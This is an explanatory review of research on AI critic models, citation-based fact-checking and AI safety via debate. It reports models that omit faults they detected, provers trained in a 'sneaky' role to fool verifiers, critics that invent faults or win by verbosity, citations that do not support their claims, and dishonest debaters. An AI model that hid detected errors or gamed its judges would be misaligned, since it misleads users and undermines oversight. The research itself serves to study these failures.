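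One reading is that the model detected faults it did not mention. But Saunders and colleagues point out that a scorer could also infer from the writing style that the author is of a kind that makes mistakes, without detecting any particular fault to report.

In newer models, researchers can compare the written reasoning with the final answer. *RPCBench* (2026) gave seven models requests for recommendations, some based on a faulty premise. In 27% of the cases where a model's reasoning identified the faulty premise, the final answer did not mention it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that when researchers insert a mistake into a model's reasoning, the model can recover without ever writing that there was a mistake. Someone who asks a question based on a false political rumour could therefore get an answer that doesn't say the rumour is false, even though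 the model had detected the problem.

### Planting faults on purpose

A human rater has to know whether a critic's objection is right before rewarding it, which can take as much expertise as writing the answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* by paying programmers to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to explain each one. The programmers also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI used the rankings to train a critic, CriticGPT, with the same kind of reinforcement learning from human feedback that produced ChatGPT.

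CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

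Training critics on planted errors would also work for some contested material. An editor could change a figure in a report on climate science, or misquote one side in an essay on abortion, and reward a critic for finding the error. This would not work for the conclusion of an essay on where COVID-19 came from, because nobody knows which conclusion is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the skill carries over from code to other subjects. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of these answers. The comparison somewhat favors CriticGPT, because the 24% covers only answers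 it had picked out and the critique itself may have swayed some raters.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, and did so more often than people. The more points a critique made, the more real bugs it caught and the more it invented. To control this, McAleese and colleagues generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and chose the one with the highest total:

total = predicted human rating + w × number of passages criticised

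A critique's score is its rating plus w for each passage it criticises. If one critique has a rating of 2.0 and criticises two passages, and another has a rating of 1.1 and criticises five, the short one scores higher when w is 0.1 (2.2 to 1.6) and the long one scores higher when w is 0.5 (3.6 to 3.0). McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would eventually lead to better models. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone and were about as thorough.

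*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer of this kind that OpenAI has since put into everyday use. According to ZenML's summary, *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), the company chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, and its own programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Developers of a fact-checking critic would face the same choice. If the critic often objected to true statements, it would supply plausible objections to people who deny established facts.

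### Answers that a weaker judge can check

Another approach is to train the answering model so that its mistakes are easier to see. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed why this might be necessary in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded a model only for getting the right answer to school mathematics problems. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew so strange that people given 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes in checking them.

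The researchers then trained the large model against a much smaller one, the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model then wrote solutions in one of two roles, "helpful" or "sneaky". A solution scored −1 if the verifier found it less convincing than average. A more convincing solution earned points if its answer was correct in the helpful role or wrong in the sneaky role, and lost points otherwise. The next round's verifier trained on the new solutions, including the sneaky ones.

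Over the training rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful model's solutions. By the end, those solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and much more often correct. They were still less accurate than solutions from the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". People also got worse at spotting the sneaky model's errors, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

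This method requires knowing which answers are correct. Kirchner and colleagues also tested training without that knowledge, rewarding a model only for convincing the verifier. This attack kept working until the fourth round of training against verifiers about a thousandth of the model's size. The attack counted as working when fewer than 20% of the model's solutions were correct. Verifiers ten times larger resisted it after the first round, at least for as long as the researchers kept trying. When a contested claim has no ground truth, developers may only be able to reward a model for convincing the judge.

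### RLAC: checking the point most likely to be wrong

A long factual answer can contain many false claims, and checking every claim takes a lot of work. An eight-sentence biography, for example, contains about 30 claims. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to pick the claim most likely to be false, and checks only that one.

Write R(a, c) = 1 if claim c in answer a is true, and 0 if it is false. The answer is completely correct only if every claim scores 1, which is the same as saying that the lowest score is 1:

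product of R(a, c) over all claims = minimum of R(a, c) over all claims

A perfect critic would always find a claim with the lowest score, so one check would be enough. Wu and colleagues therefore train the two models as opponents, the writer to maximize the average of R(a, c) and the critic, which chooses c, to minimize it.

For biographies, the critic names a sentence, states the allegedly false claim in at most eight words and gives a reason. Software first confirms that the sentence contains the claim, so the critic can't win by misquoting. A tool called FactScore then compares the claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets 1 point and the writer gets 0. If it is true, the scores are reversed. The writer produces ten biographies of each person, and training makes those that passed more likely and those that failed less likely. The critic proposes four faults per biography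 and learns from them in the same way.

Wu and colleagues trained on biographies of 120 people and tested on 50 others. The results below are for eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. FactScore here means the share of claims that are correct.

| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FactScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | none |
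| Scores from a fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | none |
| Checking every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC needs far fewer checks than a method that checks everything, and it is slightly more accurate. On answers to medical questions, RLAC raised a smaller model's score from 0.909 to 0.955, compared with 0.945 for checking everything. FactScore supplied both the training signal and the final grade, so some of the improvement may reflect that tool's quirks. For code, where the critic proposes an input that should make the program fail, RLAC raised average benchmark scores by 1.5 to 2.4 points.

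The critic performed poorly at first. Given a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic wrongly flagged the claim that she was a prominent scholar based in the United States. After training, it instead flagged the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, when the prayer had taken place in a church hall. The writer's accuracy fell slightly, from 0.653 to 0.641, while the critic was still raising bad objections, and then began to rise.

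Wu and colleagues ran two further experiments with the smaller model to test what the method depends on. In the first, they replaced the results of the check with random labels, and accuracy ended up at 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. In the second, they kept the check but stopped the critic from learning. Accuracy reached 0.825, slightly above full RLAC's 0.817, but the biographies had about 18 correct claims each instead of 22 because the writer had learned to write less.

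RLAC could be useful for established facts that people deny, as long as the reference source is sound. It is less suited to articles whose main fault is an omission, because the critic has to quote a false claim. An article on COVID-19 could state only true facts and still mislead readers by leaving out half of the evidence.

### Why critics invent faults

A critic invents faults when its reward does not depend on whether the faults exist. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe a case in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, where they trained a critic to grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and an expert's. If both grades were 0, the critic received the full reward even if the error it described did not exist.

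To fix this, they added a second model that checks whether the faults the critic reports exist and justify the grade. They multiplied the critic's reward by this model's rating, so inventing a fault now lowered the reward. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. The same model also produced the ratings in the test, so part of the rise could come from the critic learning what that model rates highly.

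Instructions can also lead a critic to invent errors. RLAC prompts its critic for exactly one error, even if there is none. Saunders and colleagues likewise made their model critique even a perfect summary, though they could use a separate score from the model to decide whether to request a critique.

Some developers reward a critic when another model's answer improves after being revised in response to its criticism. *Critique-RL* (2025) found that, on school mathematics, this reward alone did not teach the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the exact reward, the critic became so cautious that it encouraged the other model to keep wrong answers, or so aggressive that it led it to change right ones. *RefCritic* (2025) rewards the critic for correct judgements as well as for better revisions, and *ReCrit* (2026) trains directly on whether criticism turns right answers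 to science questions into wrong ones or the reverse.

A confident but false objection can make a model abandon a correct answer. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model correctly answered 17 to a geometry problem. A reviewing model objected, citing a real theorem about circles that did not support its point, and the first model changed its answer to 7.

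Making critics more reluctant to object is risky because many already miss too many errors. The imitation-trained critic in *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) marked 4% of answers as wrong when 27% were. After reinforcement learning that rewarded its critiques, it marked 21% as wrong when 29% were. In every pairing of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they made up objections to right ones. Models are especially likely to miss their own errors. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six models on questions about medical images, without telling them who had written each answer. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own.

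One way to catch more real faults without accepting more invented ones is to find faults and check them separately. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one component looks for possible errors in every part of a mathematical solution. Another decides whether each proposed error is not real, minor, or serious enough to invalidate the solution.

Checking one named error was much easier than judging a whole solution. On research-level problems, the same model ranked a wrong solution below a right one 68% of the time, but ranked a serious error above a harmless or imaginary one 90% of the time. When both methods rejected correct solutions at the same low rate, the two-part method left people with 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than a vote among many verdicts did. Training the checking component raised the reduction to 57%.

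The check has to be very accurate, because one confirmed error is enough to reject a solution. If the search proposes 20 errors in a correct solution, and the check has an independent 2% chance of wrongly confirming each one, the chance of rejecting the solution is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A critic could object to at least as many points in a long article on a disputed subject.

### When nothing outside the models can settle the point

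Researchers have started to train critics for writing tasks that have no correct answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic using scores from a judge model that reads the original text, the critique and the revision. The judge gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the writer followed the advice, and whether that aspect of the text improved. A small critic trained this way helped writers more than a much larger one without this training, on both creative writing and research reports. When the critic and the writer were trained in turn, the writer's score on one writing benchmark rose from 72.3 to 76.7.

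Here a model's opinion replaces the external check, so a "real weakness" is whatever the judge considers one. Suppose the critic says an essay defending abortion rights gives too little weight to the moral status of the fetus. Some readers would call that the essay's central failure, and others a disagreement with the author. If the judge accepts such objections more readily against one side, the critic will learn to find more faults on that side.

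*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checks, concludes that random errors in a check mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger make progress stall or collapse. A judge's bias toward long answers is an error of the second kind. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, critics without a word limit soon won by being verbose.

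Human critiques can partly stand in for the missing check. In *EnGRICH* (2026), one model learns from them to list the points that a good critique of a given text should cover, and another marks whether a new critique covers each point, omits it or gets it wrong. On a question of values, the list would reflect the views of the people who wrote the critiques, so developers would need critics from both sides. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also uses human critiques, and warns that its method may not transfer to open-ended tasks that lack such critiques or some other ground truth.

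Saunders and colleagues described two problems with critiques in 2022. Evaluating a plan to solve climate change may raise complex economic questions, and answering those may require predictions about the climate, so checking an objection can be as hard as judging the plan. And where people's preferences differ, every answer may be open to criticism. They suggest that on subjective tasks a critic could instead offer a range of objections and let each person rank the ones they care about. With this approach, no one would have to settle the question of values during training, but someone would still have to check the facts in the objections.

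## How models support and refute claims from sources

Checking a fact in an answer or in a critic's objection usually means comparing it with sources. Chatbots that search the web do this routinely and attach links to their sentences. A link makes a sentence easier to check, but it can also make a claim seem credible when the linked page doesn't support it.

### Checking a claim step by step

Suppose a user asks whether this is true: "Volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people do, and that is why the planet is warming." A system that checks claims against sources typically works as follows:

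1. It splits the claim into parts that it can check separately. Here these are whether volcanoes emit more than people, and whether volcanic carbon dioxide explains the warming.
2. It searches for documents relevant to each part.
3. It selects the passages that matter, such as an estimate of what volcanoes emit in a year.
4. It decides whether each passage supports the part, contradicts it, or does neither.
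5. It combines these decisions into a verdict on the whole claim.
6. It writes an answer and cites the passages behind the verdict.

Many systems repeat the searching and reading until they judge that they have enough evidence.

Mistakes accumulate when the system combines its decisions about the parts of a claim. A claim whose parts are joined by "and" is true only if every part is true. If a system judges each of five parts correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all five right only about 77% of the time. Passages about a single part can also disagree. Counting the passages on each side is unreliable because ten news articles may all repeat one study.

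A checker also needs a verdict for cases where the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. Without one, it has to call a claim refuted when it has only failed to find support. Failing to find proof that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory does not show that the virus came from somewhere else, especially when important data are unavailable. A checker with insufficient evidence has reason to keep searching, but if good sources conflict, more searching may only produce more sources on each side.

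Researchers define these verdicts differently. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tell their system to answer "refute" both when sources contradict a claim and when a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. They reason that the claim carries the burden of proof. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to list a protein interaction in a database, but a member of the public who reads "refuted" will probably think evidence shows the claim is false.

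### WebGPT and GopherCite

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll, and save quotes from a page. It then wrote an answer based on those quotes. It could also skip a question by marking it as nonsense or controversial.

WebGPT first learned to use a browser by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. People then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers with their quotes, and the researchers trained a reward model on most of these comparisons. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one the reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

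The quotes were mainly meant to help the raters. Finding out whether a claim is true can take expertise and hours of research. Checking whether a few quotes support it is much easier, and raters agree more often about the result. The instructions also asked for trustworthy sources, but training used only the raters' judgments of which answer was better overall. Nakano and colleagues warned that this gave the model an incentive to pick quotes that raters would find convincing, even if they did not fairly reflect the evidence. In one test, WebGPT answered that people can make a wish come true by the power of thought.

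DeepMind's GopherCite made quotes more reliable by using software that let the model quote only text that appeared word for word in a retrieved page (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Some debate experiments also check quotes automatically. GopherCite's raters judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and "supported", meaning that the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

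GopherCite's answers met both criteria 80% of the time on a set of factual questions and 67% of the time on questions that asked for explanations. When the system withheld the 30% of answers with the lowest reward-model scores, these figures rose to over 90% and over 80%.

An answer could score well on these measures without being true. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues point out that the true answer would have been hard to support, because there may be no page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings. But the model correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because it could quote an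 article debunking the myth that they use only 10%. So citation may work better for famous falsehoods, which are more likely to have been debunked, than for obscure ones.

GopherCite's reward model was given only the quote the model had chosen, not the rest of the page or the other search results, so it could not directly penalise a quote for leaving out a qualification in the next sentence. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that looks convincing to anyone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. They also note that a model could present one side of an unsettled dispute, or a majority opinion, as fact.

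### Rewarding citations with a model judge

Newer methods often have a model judge the citations, which is a form of RLAIF. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) calculates part of its reward as follows:

citation reward = 0.6 × content score + 0.4 × format score

For the content score, a judge reads a statement and the cited snippet, and rates the statement as fully supported, partially supported or not supported. The judge's instructions allow "fully supported" when the snippet supports "most information" in the statement, as long as the two are almost identical. A statement about a vaccine trial could therefore be rated fully supported even if the snippet doesn't support the word "all" in "all age groups". The formula also gives 0.4 to an answer whose citations are perfectly formatted but don't support any of its statements.

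*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a published author cited in a given passage. The model makes eight attempts at each passage, and each attempt succeeds or fails as a whole. It can choose only papers it has retrieved from the Semantic Scholar index, so it cannot invent one. The method assumes that the original author cited the right paper.

Other methods reward a whole research report. In *DR Tulu* (2025), Shao, Asai and colleagues train an 8-billion-parameter model against rubrics, which are lists of criteria for answering a particular question. Another model writes the rubrics after searching the web and comparing several of the trained model's answers, and it adds new criteria as training goes on. The new criteria help reduce reward hacking. For example, they can penalise word-for-word copying from a source, which can make a model's citations look accurate.

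The DR Tulu reward also includes a smaller component for citations that support relevant claims. Continuing the same training run with and without this component gave comparable results, so most of the training's effect seems to have come from the rubrics. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) also builds citations into its rubrics and checks whether the pieces of evidence connect.

### How often cited pages support the text

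Most links in recent models' answers work, but the linked pages often don't support the statements that cite them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. A model judge found that the page supported the statement in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on which model wrote the answer.

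The true figures may be somewhat higher. The software treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, which may not have been what the citation was meant to cover, and the judge counted uncertain cases as failures. Newer models may also do better. But when Onweller and colleagues let the models do more research by raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

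Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that some claims unsupported by their own citations matched a different page cited in the same answer, and others matched search results the chatbot never cited.

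Many errors arise when a system combines its sources. "Deep research" systems often divide the work among several models, which summarise pages, write notes and assemble the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three such systems. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. A component that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%.

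In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report came from the model that assembled it. About 31% of that model's errors were statements that its inputs did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a source. Hirsch and colleagues then told the model to avoid uncited information and gave it original snippets instead of another model's notes. With these changes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

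A report can also cite real support for a conclusion and still overstate it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett call this "smoothing" in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026). For each main conclusion in a report, they had one model collect supporting passages from the cited documents and another look for passages that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

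Each of the seven tested systems materially overstated at least 22% of its conclusions on every set of questions. The figure was 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research and about 59% to 69% for DR Tulu. Citation rewards did not prevent smoothing in DR Tulu, but its result doesn't show that they cause it, because DR Tulu is a small model. The measure may miss some one-sided reports, because it covers only contrary evidence in documents that the report cites.

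### Comparing claims with scientific consensus

A single paper may not reflect what its field has concluded. Ai and colleagues collected 718 one-sentence claims from five expert-maintained databases in molecular biology, astronomy and nuclear physics, such as the claim that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star. The databases support 403 claims and refute 315, including some about published planets that turned out not to exist.

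Claude Sonnet 4.6 first judged 406 biology claims using one expert-chosen abstract per claim. Its verdicts matched the databases 60.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% when it had five abstracts from an ordinary search. Always answering "support" would have scored about 55%. The model gave too many "refute" verdicts, often because the abstracts did not explicitly confirm the claim.

ProClaim, a system by Ai and colleagues, searches repeatedly and keeps a file of facts. It links each fact to a paper and labels the fact as supporting the claim, refuting it, or neutral. A small trained model reads the file and decides when there is enough evidence for a verdict.

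ProClaim agreed with the databases on 73% of claims. The general-purpose agents Claude Code and Codex, using the same underlying model and paper-search tools, each agreed on 68%. Much of ProClaim's lead came from nuclear physics, where the general-purpose agents often declined to answer. Both agents did better than ProClaim on two of the three biology databases.

Storing facts seems to have improved agreement with the databases. On a sample of 200 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed 77% of the time when it was given the stored facts, 70% when it was given the full texts of the same papers where available, and 65% when it was given only the abstracts.

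The claims follow a few fixed sentence patterns, and the databases may be out of date. ProClaim also used several times as much computing power as the systems it was compared with. The results are most relevant to established facts, although protein interactions are rarely the subject of campaigns to mislead the public. They have little bearing on questions that divide experts. Every claim in the test has a definite answer, so Ai and colleagues count "uncertain" as a failure to agree, but it might be the best verdict available on the origin of COVID-19.

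### When a real study is misrepresented

Misleading health claims often cite real studies. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, took 84 such claims, each with the study it misrepresented and an expert's explanation of the mistake. They asked three models whether each claim was correct. The table shows how often the models gave the expected answer, "incorrect".

| Model | Without the study | With the study, short instructions | With the study, detailed instructions |
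|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 32.5% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.1% | 39.7% | 73.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 19.8% | 44.6% |

All three models did better without the study. One possible reason is that the claims and expert reviews are public, so the models may have seen them in training. The study may also have drawn the models' attention to the findings that made the claim look plausible. The instructions differed too, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the study.

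Ghafoor and colleagues then compared the models' reasons with the experts' when the model had read the full study and reached the right verdict. They used GPT-5 to break each explanation into lines of reasoning, each centred on one fallacy. Only 10% to 19% of the models' lines of reasoning matched an expert's, but 80% to 87% either matched or passed a check that they were faithful to the study, relevant, and sufficient to justify the verdict. On a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, for instance, the expert objected to a hasty generalisation. The model made the same objection and added a valid one about evidence the claim left out.

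Different reasoning is therefore not necessarily bad. But the models being tested also judged relevance and sufficiency, and one of the researchers, who knew which model had written what, checked faithfulness to the study. Every claim was also false, so a model that called everything incorrect would have had a perfect verdict score.

### A faithful answer from fringe sources

A model can report its sources accurately and still mislead if the sources are bad. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) built two assistants on GPT-5.1 with OpenAI's ordinary tools for customising ChatGPT. They gave each one ten papers from viXra, a repository for alternative scientific views. One set was about gravitational waves and the other about the fine-structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that describes the strength of electromagnetism.

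The assistants were also instructed to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Physicists gave marks out of ten for the answers to 11 questions. Ordinary ChatGPT got marks from 6 to 10, while the customised assistants mostly got between 0 and 2. For example, one answer from the gravitational-wave assistant was that the waves are real but are not ripples in spacetime.

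This shows that whoever configures an assistant can decide which sources it treats as reliable, and that a user may not be able to tell. The non-physicists among the researchers could not have spotted the errors without help. The researchers did not test the papers without the instructions, so the result doesn't show that a model will accept any paper it finds.

One question was whether the fine-structure constant can be expressed using the Madelung constant, a number from the physics of crystals. The assistant said yes and attributed an exact formula to an author named Pellis. The physicists said no and called the numerical match a coincidence. If a reader found the formula in the Pellis paper, the citation would be accurate, but the answer would still be wrong.

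| Question about the source | Pellis paper | Training that rewards it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Yes | *ATTRICITE* allows only indexed papers, and GopherCite allows only exact quotes from retrieved pages |
| Does it contain the claim? | Yes, if the reader finds the formula there | WebGPT and GopherCite used human raters; DR Tulu and *DEEPRUBRIC* use model judges |
| Is it representative of the evidence? | No | Mostly none, though DR Tulu's rubrics can ask for evidence that an answer omits |
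| Should the reader trust it? | No | WebGPT asked raters to consider it; GopherCite accepted whatever the search engine returned |

Current training mostly rewards a model for citing a source that exists and contains the claim, because a program or judge can check both using the answer and the cited text. Checking whether the source is representative requires other documents, which the answer may not mention. Whether the source can be trusted depends on things like the author's record and whether others have repeated the result. A list of approved sources would help only partly. Menick and colleagues note that even relatively good sources contain errors and that no list would cover every claim.

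A judge could compare the sources in an answer about human-caused warming with the published scientific consensus. Experts who weigh the evidence on the origin of COVID-19 differently may also disagree about which selection of sources is fair. A quote from a philosopher who thinks abortion is permissible supports only the claim that the philosopher holds that view.

Both Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues suggested exposing cherry-picked quotes by having a second model search for evidence against the claim. The judge would then see some of what the first model left out, provided that the second model could find it and the judge could tell which evidence was better.

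## The debate game and the argument for it

A second model that looks for contrary evidence is more useful if it has an incentive to search thoroughly. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed creating that incentive by making the two models opponents and rewarding whichever one the judge favours. The three, who worked at OpenAI, wanted people to be able to supervise models with more knowledge than they have. Christiano had been looking for ways to break hard questions into easier ones. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving describes debate as a variant of that idea.

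### The rules

1. Two models, here called Alice and Bob, receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. Whatever the winner gains, the loser loses, so neither can profit by helping the other.

Irving and colleagues suggest telling the judge to favour the debater who said the most useful true thing. Alice and Bob can be copies of one model, which keeps them equally strong. The debates serve as training, and afterwards the model can answer users without debating. Neither debater has to lie, since both may give the same answer. Many experiments do assign one debater a false answer, to test whether the honest one wins.

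Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only about the passport, not about beaches or prices. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she has given up on Alaska and should lose.

This strictness keeps debates short. All the relevant points and counterpoints form a tree far too large to show to a person, and a debate follows a single path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't evaluate an opening move, but can count the score after two strong players finish the game, and the result is evidence about the opening.

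### Why it pays to attack the weakest step

The proposal assumes, in Irving and colleagues' words, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a claim to test by experiment, but there is also an argument for it.

Suppose Alice's answer depends on several steps, all of which have to be true. If the answer is false, at least one step is false. Alice must make every step look sound, while Bob only has to expose one. Write p(i) for the probability that the judge sides with Bob if the debate turns to step i. If Bob can challenge one step, he should choose the one with the highest p(i), so

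Alice's chance of winning = 1 − (highest p(i))

If Bob's chances of winning on five steps are 5%, 5%, 10%, 5% and 80%, he attacks the fifth, and Alice wins 20% of the time. Better arguments for the other four steps would not help her, so she has to repair the fifth or choose another answer. The same reasoning applies to RLAC's critic, which picks the claim most likely to be false. In RLAC, however, a reference source determines whether the claim is false, while in a debate Alice can reply and the judge decides.

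Alice therefore gains by telling the truth only if Bob can find the false step and the judge can recognise it as false. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned both conditions, asking whether the premise holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one dishonest, saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the dishonest one could choose misleading pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels in a debate, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. That figure fell to 74.4% when the dishonest program did not have to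 name a digit in advance, which is a good reason to make debaters state their answers before they argue.

### What the complexity result says

Irving and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that a weak judge can settle very hard questions. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists roughly define a feasible computation as one that runs in polynomial time.

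Working alone, such a judge can decide the problems in a class called P. If one debater supplies a solution, the judge can also decide problems in NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, like a completed sudoku. An opponent extends the range further. The correct answer is "yes" exactly when

Alice can make a first statement and then answer each of Bob's replies so that, whatever he says, the judge accepts in the end.

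If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can decide every problem in PSPACE when both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how the game works. There are 82,025 primes up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576). Suppose Alice says there are 82,100. She must then say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 82,100, so at least one of them is false. If she gives the correct 43,390 for the lower half, she has to give 38,710 for the upper half, which is 75 too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. After 20 rounds a single number remains. To catch the lie, the judge only has to check Alice's addition and test whether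 that number is prime.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

- The debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.
- The judge follows a fixed procedure without mistakes.
- The question has a definite answer.
- Nothing in the argument is left to chance. In a simulation with random events, a dishonest debater could pick events that each look plausible but together produce a wildly improbable outcome.

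Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real models to reach all of PSPACE. The result shows that a judge's limited ability need not by itself limit what debate can settle, but it doesn't establish that human judges are good enough.

### Consultancy

A judge who reads a debate hears from an opponent, but also gets more information than someone who sees only an answer. To separate these effects, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues unopposed for one answer and the judge may be allowed to ask questions. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer in some sessions, often half of them.

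A consultant can quote the one study that helps its case and leave out the five that don't, and the judge may not know to ask about them. In a debate, Bob is rewarded for bringing up the other five. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also includes a comparison in which the judge sees only the answer, so readers can tell whether one-sided advice is better than none.

### Following a claim down to something checkable

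In the earlier dispute over volcanoes, Alice cites a study finding that people emit far more carbon dioxide than volcanoes do, and Bob makes the familiar reply that it leaves out eruptions on the sea floor. Alice answers that the study's table has a separate row for undersea volcanoes, which is included in the total. Bob can deny that the row exists or that the total includes it, but the judge can settle either point by reading the table, without knowing any geology. If Bob had instead challenged how the scientists measured the gas, the debate would have needed more rounds and perhaps a better-informed judge.

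A debate about the origin of COVID-19 may never reach such a table. Alice, arguing for a natural origin, points out that many early cases clustered around a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. Bob replies that doctors looked hardest for cases near the market. Alice answers that early patients with no known link to the market also tended to live near it. The debate now depends on how many early cases went unrecorded and where those people lived. Experts who have read the same studies disagree about this, so the judge has to choose between experts, which the debate should have made unnecessary. Irving and colleagues point out that debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin.

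They do suggest that the judge in such a debate should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could do better. Bob could then defeat an overconfident Alice by showing that the missing records might change the answer. But if the judge accepts this argument too easily, debaters will use it on every question.

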